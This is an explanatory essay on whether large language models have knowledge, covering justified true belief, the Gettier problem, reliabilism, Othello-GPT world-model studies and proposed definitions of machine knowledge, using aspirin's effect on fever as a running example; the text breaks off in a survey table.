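# Do Large Language Models Know Anything? Justified True Belief, Causal Explanation and the Comparison with Human Knowledge

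## What it is to know something, and what a language model does

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it, and how it differs from a correct guess. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Any leading model will correctly answer yes when asked whether aspirin lowers fever. Whether it *knows* this is a harder question, which depends partly on what knowing requires and partly on what goes on inside and around the model.

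The aspirin claim is a convenient test case because hardly anyone disputes it and the evidence is easy to find. *The 125th Anniversary of Aspirin* (Werz, Stettler and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 392 adults with feverish respiratory infections took a single dose of aspirin, paracetamol or placebo. Aspirin began to work after half an hour, had its largest effect at two and a half to three hours, and was clearly more effective than the placebo. The higher dose had a larger effect than the lower. Werz, Stettler and colleagues include employees of Bayer, which sells the drug, so a second source is useful. The systematic review *Nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs in acute viral respiratory tract infections* found, with moderate certainty, a large reduction in fever across two randomised trials with 186 participants.

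### Justified true belief

Knowing that aspirin lowers fever is propositional knowledge, knowledge that something is the case. On the best-known analysis, a person S knows a claim *p* exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The claim is true.
2. S believes it.
3. S has a justification for this belief.

Philosophers abbreviate this to JTB, for justified true belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the analysis was first spelled out by its twentieth-century critics, and the idea that most of the philosophical tradition accepted it is a convenient fiction.

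The truth condition means that nobody can know something false, however confident they are. Someone who is certain that aspirin *raises* a fever does not know that it does. In 2016 many people would have said they "knew" that Hillary Clinton was going to win the presidency, but most epistemologists treat this use of the word as exaggeration. A claim can also be true without anyone having proved it, as it was true that aspirin lowers fevers before anyone ran a trial.

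The belief condition excludes people who have the right words without holding the view. An actor who says on stage that aspirin lowers fever says something true but may have no opinion about it. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to being sure, rather than just fairly high confidence. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford challenged this condition with the example of Albert, who correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing. Albert also gets most of the other history questions right, so he evidently learned the facts once and retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others answer that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he doesn't know the date after all. The example is relevant to machines because they can produce right answers while disclaiming them.

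The justification condition excludes luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) gives the example of Hal, a hypochondriac who can't help believing that he has a fatal illness and who happens to have one. Hal is right by accident, as is a man who becomes convinced in a dream that aspirin lowers fever.

This last condition is usually taken to require that the belief rest on a good argument, or something equally good, and not just that the believer could produce one. Imagine a pharmacist who has read all the trials of aspirin but believes it works only because her horoscope recommended it. She has good reasons for her belief, which epistemologists call propositional justification. But her belief does not rest on those reasons, so it lacks doxastic justification, the kind that knowledge is thought to need.

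### The Gettier problem

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two cases in which someone has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge. In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but all his evidence is about Jones, and the belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket.

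The argument depends on only two assumptions, both hard to give up: a person can be justified in believing something false, and justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from a justified belief.

In a similar invented case, Ana believes that aspirin lowers fever only because she read in a respected medical journal that a trial had found this. The trial never took place, and a researcher made up the figures. Her belief is true and she had good reason to trust the journal, but the trial she relies on has no connection with aspirin's actual effect on fever.

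The obvious repair is to require that the belief not depend on a falsehood. This rules out the cases of Smith and Ana, but not that of Henry, who drives through a county full of barn façades, happens to look at the one real barn, and believes that he is looking at a barn. He hasn't inferred this from anything false, but he is right only by luck. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding conditions would never work as long as they left room for error, because one could take a justified false belief that met the new condition and change the story so that the belief was true by chance.

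Several other responses are still in play.

- Reliabilists shift attention from the believer's reasons to the process that produced the belief, and ask whether it yields mostly true beliefs. This explains why guesses fail. It does less for Henry, whose eyesight is perfectly reliable.
- Virtue epistemologists ask whether the belief is true *because* of the believer's skill. Ernest Sosa's comparison is with an archer whose well-aimed arrow is blown off course by one gust and back on target by another: the shot was skilful and it hit, but it did not hit through skill. Smith's belief is like that. Sosa accepts that Henry, on this account, does know.
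- Timothy Williamson declines to analyse knowledge at all. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, which nobody can split into a belief plus some facts about the world. It still guarantees truth. One consequence is that people can lack knowledge without being able to tell: a citizen who has not yet heard of Lincoln's assassination reasonably thinks he knows that Lincoln is President.

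### Reasons or a good track record

Epistemologists also disagree about what justification is, and this disagreement probably matters more for language models than the Gettier problem does. Internalism is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, typically as reasons, though some internalists require only that it be part of the believer's mental life. The usual argument for internalism involves a brain in a vat that is fed exactly the experiences you have had. The brain would believe what you believe, and would seemingly be just as justified, even though nearly all its beliefs about its surroundings would be false.

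Externalists deny that justification is wholly internal, and reliabilism is the main form of externalism. Its classic statement is Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman observed that wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation tend to produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning tend to produce true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that caused it. The process need not be perfect, and he left the required success rate vague. For reasoning and memory he required conditional reliability, meaning that the outputs are mostly true *given* true inputs, and he required the input beliefs to be justified too. On this theory, a believer may be unable to defend a justified belief. For example, a grandfather may have learned about aspirin from a good source sixty years ago and forgotten which. Goldman can appeal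 to the history of the belief, while an internalist has to find some present ground for it, such as the feeling of remembering.

Goldman also saw the main technical difficulty. The process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly ("reading", "reading medical journals", "reading this journal on a Tuesday"), and its rate of success depends on the description. He had no precise rule for choosing a description.

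The best-known objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 described Norman, a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Under simple reliabilism, this belief is justified, but most people intuitively think it is not. Some reliabilists reply that people consult a mental list of processes they already trust, and that clairvoyance is not on the list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). This explains the intuition but does not quite show that it is correct. A language model that gives accurate answers but has no access to what makes them accurate would be in something like Norman's position.

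### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing why

A nurse who lowers a patient's temperature by giving the right dose at the right time knows *how* to treat a fever. Gilbert Ryle held that knowing facts about swimming, however many, does not amount to knowing how to swim, but later philosophers have argued that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Someone can also know that aspirin lowers fever without knowing *why*. During infection, the body makes a substance called prostaglandin E2. As *Monoacylglycerol Lipase Regulates Fever Response* explains, this substance acts on neurons in the brain's preoptic area, causing the body to produce more heat and lose less. Aspirin lowers fever by disabling the cyclooxygenase enzymes the body needs to make prostaglandins. Most people who keep aspirin at home have never heard of this mechanism, but they still know that aspirin works.

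### How a language model is made

Training begins with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers (written θ) that training sets. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

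$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the text reads "aspirin lowers fever" and, to use invented numbers, the network gives "fever" a probability of 0.05 after "aspirin lowers". The loss on that token is about 3.0. If adjusting the weights raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training repeats this across the whole corpus, which Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts at more than 10 trillion tokens for its model Claude Opus 5. The loss formula has no term for truth. A false sentence in the corpus affects the weights in the same way as a true one, so training favors truth only to the extent that true things are easier to predict or written down more often.

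The resulting network continues text. Give it the opening of a quack's pamphlet and it will write more of the pamphlet. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers and then on feedback. In the common method, people (or other models) compare two answers *a* and *b* to the same question, and a second network learns a score *r* such that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

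Developers then adjust the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting network. This reinforces whatever answers the judges prefer, which are often true but can also be ones that only sound right.

Some tasks allow a stricter reward signal because a program can check whether a sum is right, code passes its tests or a formal proof is valid. The reward then depends on the check instead of on anyone's taste. No such program can find out whether aspirin lowers fever. It can only compare the model's answer with one that a person has already marked correct, based on evidence from patients.

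Many current models also write out reasoning before the answer. The network predicts each token from all the text before it, so an intermediate result in the reasoning can affect what follows. Training that rewards correct final answers encourages whatever reasoning text tends to lead to them, but it doesn't ensure that the text accurately describes how the network reached its answer.

Finally, a language model can use tools. To search, the network writes a query in an agreed format, ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the text, and the network continues predicting from there. A proof checker is used in the same way, but it determines whether a proof is valid independently of the network. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can formalise mathematical proofs and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are other running copies or models that it gives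 parts of a job.

### Which thing is "the model"?

People use "the model" to mean the bare network, the trained assistant, or the whole system with its tools and filters. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with identical weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two score about the same except when those safeguards trigger, in which case Fable 5 performs like an older model, Opus 4.8. So the question of what Claude Fable 5 knows about biology could have one answer for the network and another for the product.

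The aspirin claim also needs a separate assessment for the bare network, the assistant and the full system. The bare network gives "fever" a high probability in most contexts and a low one in the quack's pamphlet, so it is hard to attribute any belief to it. The assistant asserts the claim consistently in its own voice, but may have no source to offer. The full system can find and cite the trial of 392 adults, in which case some of the credit belongs to the search engine and the people who ran the trial. Adding tools can also make the answer worse. A system that faithfully summarises whatever it retrieves is conditionally reliable in Goldman's sense, and a bad page can make it miss a truth that the network would have produced unaided.

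Whether people can gain knowledge from an AI system is a separate question from whether the system knows anything. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes AI as an object of knowledge, as a tool for human knowers, and possibly as a knower itself. He finds it fair to say that AlphaFold 2's record of predicting protein shapes justifies people in believing its next prediction. This leaves open whether AlphaFold 2 knows anything, since a person can learn the temperature from a good thermometer even though the thermometer doesn't know it.

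To judge whether a given network, assistant or system knows that aspirin lowers fever, we first have to choose a standard of knowledge, because evidence that satisfies a reliabilist may not satisfy an internalist. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formulates five definitions for language models alone. The next question is whether the model has the belief, since without a belief there is nothing to justify. Then comes reliability, which outsiders can measure by counting right and wrong answers. Reasons are harder to test, because a tester must find out both whether the model has them and whether its answer rests on them. Causal explanation comes last. Most people who take aspirin know that it lowers fever without being able to explain how, and a model could too.

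## The argument that models only correlate words

A popular argument would make most of these tests unnecessary. It starts from the way developers build language models and concludes that the result cannot know that aspirin lowers fever, however well it answers questions about aspirin. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. A system trained to predict text acquires only correlations between words.
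3. Correlations between words are not beliefs about the world, reasons for beliefs, or a grasp of causes.
4. Knowing a fact requires a belief about the world and, on most accounts, reasons for it.
5. So a language model doesn't know anything.

A reliabilist would require a reliable process instead of reasons, but would still require belief. Defenders of the argument rely on different steps, so an objection can defeat one version without applying to another.

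### Versions of the argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) discuss meaning rather than knowledge. They treat meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is normally about something outside language. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. They argue that a system that has received only expressions has nothing from which to learn the pairing, however much text it receives.

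In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only repeat something B used to say in reply to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she reads meaning into the reply herself. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and cannot help her. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not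 going to get away with this!"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considers a chatbot that answers "Burundi" when asked which country lies south of Rwanda. The network has computed that "Burundi" is a likely next word, and he argues that knowing this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, one can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. Shanahan accepts that a network stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks that an encyclopedia literally knows where Burundi is.

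In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) draw the most sweeping conclusion, that crediting models with human-like knowledge is a category mistake. A category mistake assigns something a property that things of its kind can't have, as when someone asks what a prime number weighs. They call the statistically correlated text that models do have "knowledgeS", short for simulated knowledge. On their account, belief is "thinking with assent", and machines have no mental states with which to assent. They add that models lack all three components of justified true belief, including truth. The point about truth is confused, because the truth condition applies to the claim, and "aspirin lowers fever" is true whoever or whatever produces the sentence. They seem to mean that models don't *aim* at truth, which is an objection about belief or justification.

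Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens, with the model's next-token probabilities setting the odds of each step. Nothing in this procedure marks a continuation as true. They then compare human and machine judgement at seven stages and find a "fault line" at each:

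- People start from perception and social contact, and models from text.
- People parse situations, and models split strings into tokens.
- People draw on memories and an intuitive sense of how objects and minds work, and models on statistical associations.
- Emotions and goals direct human judgement, and models have neither.
- People reason with causal models, and models with surface correlations.
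- People notice when they are unsure and can withhold judgement, and models must always produce an output.
- Human judgements express values and have consequences for the person judging, and a model's are only predictions.

They call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces the weighing of evidence and users feel that they know something without having done that work. Epistemia can occur even when every answer is right. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes it as a flaw in how people interpret models, although the earlier paper attributed it to the systems' architecture and denied that it was a psychological quirk. The warning to users is reasonable, but a user's failure to check the aspirin claim doesn't settle what the model knows.

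Describing a model's output as a random walk is correct, but it doesn't show that the model only correlates words. The description leaves out how the network computes the probabilities, which depend on all the text so far. A chess grandmaster's moves also form a sequence in which each move has some probability given the game so far, and this doesn't imply that she has no idea what is on the board.

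### Othello-GPT

Researchers have best tested the inference from "trained to predict text" to "acquires only correlations between words" using the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of other discs, some of which change with every move.

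Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers never gave the network the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares were next to each other. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

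The network might have memorised games. To test this, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to read from its internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

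A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the activations mid-computation until the probe's output showed one disc with a changed colour. The network's predictions then fit the altered board, as they should if it was using its internal board. They contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 when the researchers scored the unaltered predictions against the new board. The method also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59, which is hard to explain by correlations between moves in game transcripts.

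One weakness was that the successful probe was nonlinear. A probe of that kind can do some computing of its own, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, perhaps the probe worked out the board and the network didn't. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry. They used linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations. When these had to sort squares into black, white and empty, they were right about 75% of the time. When the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The network had a board all along, but it coded the colours in a way the first researchers hadn't expected. Changing a disc now took a single addition,

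$$x' = x + \alpha\, v_{\text{mine}},$$

where *x* is the network's activations, $v_{\text{mine}}$ is the direction the probe had found for "mine", and α sets the size of the push. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position.

Later work found similar representations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) points to comparable representations in chess-playing models. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a network trained on the steps of Sudoku solutions. The network represented the puzzle by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than cell by cell, and used that representation in its answers.

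So training a system to predict text doesn't mean it learns only correlations between words. The training objective determines what lowers the loss, and sometimes the best way to lower it is to represent whatever the text is about. One could still call the internal board a very complicated correlation, but if "correlation" covers anything a network can learn from data, it is no longer obvious that correlations can't amount to beliefs about the world.

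### How good is the internal board?

Some people doubt that Othello-GPT has a proper world model. Nanda and colleagues themselves found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. It presumably has shortcuts for positions where most of the squares are full. But editing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves in the right way.

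Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) present a more serious challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They reasoned that a network with a real model of the Othello board should rely on it when learning something new. They took networks already trained on Othello and trained them a little further on small datasets in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that uses a model of the board should give that board the same label each time. It should also tend to label different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. In a further test, a model that had learned to output whole boards often got squares wrong, but its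 mistaken boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves.

They found a similar pattern in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical force law, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses, and didn't depend on distance at all. At best, such a network has what the philosopher L.A. Paul calls instrumental knowledge.

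These findings conflict less than they appear to. The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board for the task it was trained on, and Vafa and colleagues show that such networks don't readily carry the board over to other tasks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as having a world model that explains only part of its behaviour, while brittle rules of thumb explain the rest. This is probably the fairest reading, and it still contradicts the claim that prediction can produce only correlations between words.

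Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that Othello-GPT has an internal board but distinguishes using a map from making one. Two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes will answer every question about those places identically, including questions about routes the mapmaker never thought of. But given reports about the connections between places in a new area, one system might be able to draw a new map and the other might not. The evidence from Othello-GPT is about using a map and doesn't settle whether the model can make one. Using a map may be enough for propositional knowledge, though, since a tourist who reads a city map correctly knows where the station is.

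Aspirin is also harder to learn about from text than Othello. In Othello, the rules and a sequence of moves together determine a unique board (*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, 2026). Medical text doesn't determine the facts about aspirin in this way, because it contains both true and false sentences about the drug. Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn to represent the situation underlying its training text. Establishing that a particular model has done so for drugs and fevers requires separate evidence, including evidence from probes that look for a representation of truth.

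### People also learn from text

A model may learn only from text, but people learn most of their facts that way too. Very few people who know that aspirin lowers fever have compared treated patients with untreated ones. Someone whose fever falls after they take aspirin can't tell from that one occasion whether the aspirin lowered it. In Shanahan's example, Alice confirms where Burundi is by looking at Wikipedia. If reading could teach only correlations between words, she wouldn't know where Burundi is either.

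The usual reply is that people bring an understanding of the world to what they read. Alice has moved around in space and seen what maps stand for, and someone reading an aspirin leaflet has probably had a fever. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has never encountered a human body but has read millions of patient reports and learned what a diagnosis sounds like. Most patients would lose confidence in that doctor if they found out.

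Bender and Koller argue that children don't even learn language from words alone. They cite reports that Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German, and that English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a live speaker but not after hearing them on television or radio. These findings about children don't rule out other kinds of learner acquiring a language from text, and language models have become fluent in German that way.

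The point about perception is stronger, but it works better for some facts than for others. Someone who has never felt hot or ill is plausibly missing part of what "fever" means. The same claim is less plausible for prostaglandin E2, which nobody has seen or felt and which pharmacology students learn about from words and diagrams. A person blind from birth can also know that ripe tomatoes are red. A defender can answer that such people build on other experiences, of substances, of bodies and of one thing acting on another. That may well be true, but then knowledge requires only some perceptual contact with the world, rather than contact with the particular thing known, and it becomes much harder to say how much is enough.

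Many current models also train on images and sound. Bender and Koller accept that pairing text with photographs can supply some of what is missing from text alone. Krzanowski and Lipińska disagree, arguing that pictures and recordings are just more binary data. By that reasoning, people could not see, because the signals in the optic nerve are also all of one kind, electrical pulses. The important thing is what the signals carry information about.

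Another possible difference is that people judge their sources. Quattrociocchi and his collaborators had 50 people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. Even when the models reached conclusions similar to people's, their explanations drew on patterns of language, while people referred to facts, past events and experience. This suggests a difference in how they judge sources, but people and models don't always reach a judgement in the way they explain it.

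Human readers learn from testimony, and Wu allows that this can give them real understanding, even of things they couldn't have established by investigation. So a model isn't disqualified from knowing about aspirin just because it has never examined a patient. But the fact that people also learn by reading isn't enough to show that the model does know.

### Which claims can tests settle?

Several parts of the argument can be tested, even though some of its defenders present them as consequences of how language models work. Researchers can check whether a network has an internal structure that matches part of the world, as they did with Othello. They can measure whether a model's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy, which bears on Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty. They can also ask a model about the effects of interventions that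 its training text doesn't describe, which bears on whether anything can learn causes from text.

Bender and Koller's argument also implies a prediction: a system trained only on text will eventually fail a sensitive enough test, as the octopus does with the bear. But they consider what would follow if a model trained on separate texts in, for example, English and French, with nothing to link them, translated as well as a model trained on paired translations. They write that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who explained every success this way would no longer be making a prediction.

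By contrast, no test of a model's answers or activations could settle the claim that belief requires consciousness. Krzanowski and Lipińska endorse the view that justified true belief presupposes a mind and consciousness, and say that we would have to redefine "belief" to credit machines with it. If they are right about the word, it hardly matters whether a model only correlates words, because a machine with a perfect internal model of human physiology would still know nothing about aspirin if it weren't conscious.

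The definition has some support, since the clearest examples of believers are conscious creatures, and judging that something is true often feels like something. However, a nurse in dreamless sleep still believes that aspirin lowers fever, so a belief doesn't have to be conscious. Defenders then have to say that only a creature *capable* of consciousness can have beliefs, and they need a reason beyond the fact that all the familiar cases are like that. The definition also doesn't show that machines lack consciousness, and there is no agreed test for that. It settles the question only for people who accept it. Krzanowski and Lipińska note that reliabilism could allow machine knowledge, but their study doesn't cover theories beyond justified true belief.

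Shanahan's standard lies between the two. He holds that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from the world. This is partly a proposal about how to use the word "belief", but actual systems can meet or fail the standard. He thinks it is a category mistake to equate knowing which word comes next with knowing a fact, but not to attribute beliefs to a whole system that has a network as one of its parts. He thinks a simple chatbot has no beliefs, but he explicitly doesn't rule them out for every possible system based on a language model.

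### Later training and tool use

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings of text. They say it doesn't cover models trained further on reading-comprehension data, and they concede that a learner able to interpret the tests included with computer programs would have partial access to what the programs mean. Most current assistants have had further training, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them, and their giving sensible advice about bears doesn't refute it.

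Shanahan thought that training on human feedback changed little, because the network still predicts likely words, but now those that raters would approve of. This is a fair description of training on preferences, but it fits less well when the reward depends on whether a program runs or a proof is valid. A program can pass its tests even if nobody has written it before and no rater would recognise it as correct.

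He takes tools more seriously. If a system regularly consults a reliable source and corrects itself, he says, it becomes more tempting to credit it with beliefs, though the network inside it is still a sequence predictor. He also imagines a system that makes guesses about an image, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and retrains itself to avoid the false ones. Speaking of belief in that case would "perhaps be less problematic". Current systems do part of this when they run their own code, read the error message and fix the mistake, although the correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation and leaves the weights unchanged.

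Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that search, tools and external memory make a system more convincing without giving it more knowledge. This is true of a system that cites sources it hasn't used, but not of one that submits each proof to a checker and discards those that fail, because the check determines which answers the system gives. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accept that external mechanisms can constrain what a model produces, and it is unclear why such a constraint shouldn't contribute to knowledge when the mechanism is part of the system being discussed.

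None of these changes affects Krzanowski and Lipińska's version of the argument, because it rests on a definition, which training and equipment can't alter. They allow that future AI, perhaps of a different design, might meet the standard of justified true belief.

Shanahan's standard gives the most informative result for the aspirin claim. A bare network can't check the claim, but a system with a search tool can look up the trials, and could change its answer if they had found that aspirin doesn't lower fever. The system can't run a trial by giving people aspirin and taking their temperature, but most people who know that aspirin lowers fever have never run one either.

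## Choosing a standard of knowledge for a machine

A system that looks up the aspirin trials, and would change its answer if they had come out differently, comes close to meeting Shanahan's standard for having a belief. Whether it *knows* that aspirin lowers fever depends on what knowledge requires beyond belief, which computer scientists have mostly left vague. In a common test, researchers give a model an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and credit it with knowing the fact if it continues with "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues point out that the same model may complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and adapted each one to language models.

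### Five definitions

Four of the five standards require belief. Fierro and colleagues say a model believes a claim when it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as Berlin over Hamburg.

The strictest definition builds on Crispin Sartwell, who argued in 1992 that knowledge is simply true belief. He could do without justification because he didn't count guesses as beliefs. On his view a belief has to fit into a system of other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. A model believes a claim *p* in the strong sense if

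1. it believes *p*,
2. it believes every claim that *p* implies, and
3. it believes no claim that implies that *p* is false.

The model knows *p* if *p* is true and the model believes both *p* and everything *p* implies. No human could meet this standard, because in standard logic any claim implies every logical truth, including ones too long for anyone to read. A doctor who failed to believe even one of these truths wouldn't know that aspirin lowers fever. In practice, a tester can only sample a few implications.

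In the second definition, justified true belief, the justification condition is that the model or its inference be "partially interpretable". Fierro and colleagues attribute this definition to Robert Nozick, which is odd because he is best known for replacing justification with a requirement that beliefs track the truth.

The third starts from Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and has no parts. For a model, this means the claim must be in its "knowledge bank", a store from which someone could extract what it knows. If the store is just whatever the model outputs, then the model knows everything it says. If the store is a distinct component, nobody had yet found one. Either way, this version doesn't guarantee that what is known is true, as Williamson insisted it must be, and Fierro and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix.

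The virtue definition, taken from Zagzebski, requires a true belief whose cause is "motivated only by truthfulness". An assistant trained on human preferences would have trouble meeting this requirement, since it answers a question about aspirin as it does partly because raters liked similar answers. "Only" may also be too strict for people, since a chemist who wants both to be right and to get a promotion can still learn things.

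The last definition comes from J.L. Austin and is about predictive success. It relaxes the strict definition in two ways: the model has to get right only the *relevant* implications of *p*, and it only has to do so with high probability. Fierro and colleagues write this as

$$P(M \text{ believes } q \mid p \text{ implies } q) > 0.95,$$

where *M* is the model, *q* is a relevant claim and 0.95 is an example of a threshold. For aspirin, the relevant claims might include that a feverish adult's temperature will probably be lower two hours after a dose. Someone still has to decide which claims are relevant, and the answer will be different for a nurse and a chemist.

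### Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals?

Fierro and colleagues tried the definitions on a small version of Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, as mammals should. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore failed the third condition for strong belief, so by the strict definition it did not know that platypuses are mammals.

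The model had knowledge under the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals and so leads to few wrong predictions. It also met the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model listed the traits of mammals, noted that platypuses are warm-blooded, have hair or fur and produce milk, and concluded that they are mammals despite their eggs. The other two definitions did not produce a result. Fierro and colleagues advise against using the knowledge bank, and they consider how to test for intellectual virtue an open question.

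It is not clear that the model fails the strict definition, because the contradiction may come from treating a loose generalisation as a strict one. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, and they mean it as a generalisation with exceptions, as when they say that birds fly. The model named the exception in its step-by-step answer, where it described monotremes as mammals that lay eggs.

The same problem could arise with aspirin. Suppose a model generates three statements: aspirin lowers fever, aspirin is a blood thinner, and blood thinners don't affect fever. Under the strict definition, the model wouldn't know that aspirin lowers fever. A tester should then ask whether *any* blood thinner lowers fever. If the model answers "yes, aspirin", its statement about blood thinners was only loosely worded, but if it answers "no", it really does hold inconsistent views.

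### Interpretable is not the same as justified

The platypus explanation passed because its steps were correct and supported the conclusion. That is a sensible test, but it isn't what "partially interpretable" means. A process is interpretable if people can follow it, even if it is a very bad process. A program that answered medical questions from a table of horoscopes would be completely interpretable, but its belief about aspirin would be unjustified even if the table happened to be right. Conversely, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood how vision works.

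Fierro and colleagues explain in a footnote that a model meets the condition if it can provide a rationale, possibly by ad hoc methods. A model could therefore meet it with a rationale that played no part in producing the answer. The pharmacist who has read the trials but trusts her horoscope could also provide an excellent rationale, but her belief would not be based on it.

Their practical protocol is stricter and requires either training text that unambiguously states the claim or reasoning that derives it from established claims. The second option is close to an internalist standard, provided the model actually used the reasoning. The first is weaker, because unreliable text can also state a claim unambiguously. Fierro and colleagues also mention a proposal that a well-calibrated probability could serve as justification, meaning that answers given at, say, 80% confidence are right 80%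 of the time. They suggest that all such methods need some interpretability, but a tester can check calibration by comparing confidence with results, without knowing how the network works. Calibration is a reliabilist standard, so a definition that covers both it and step-by-step reasoning leaves the main disagreement about justification unresolved.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

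Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, recruited mainly through mailing lists. About half were philosophers and 36% were computer scientists. They asked respondents to imagine that forensic and DNA analysis had established that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and then to rate statements about what it takes to know this.

| Definition | Llama 3 on platypuses | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
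|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, with its implications | Fails | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
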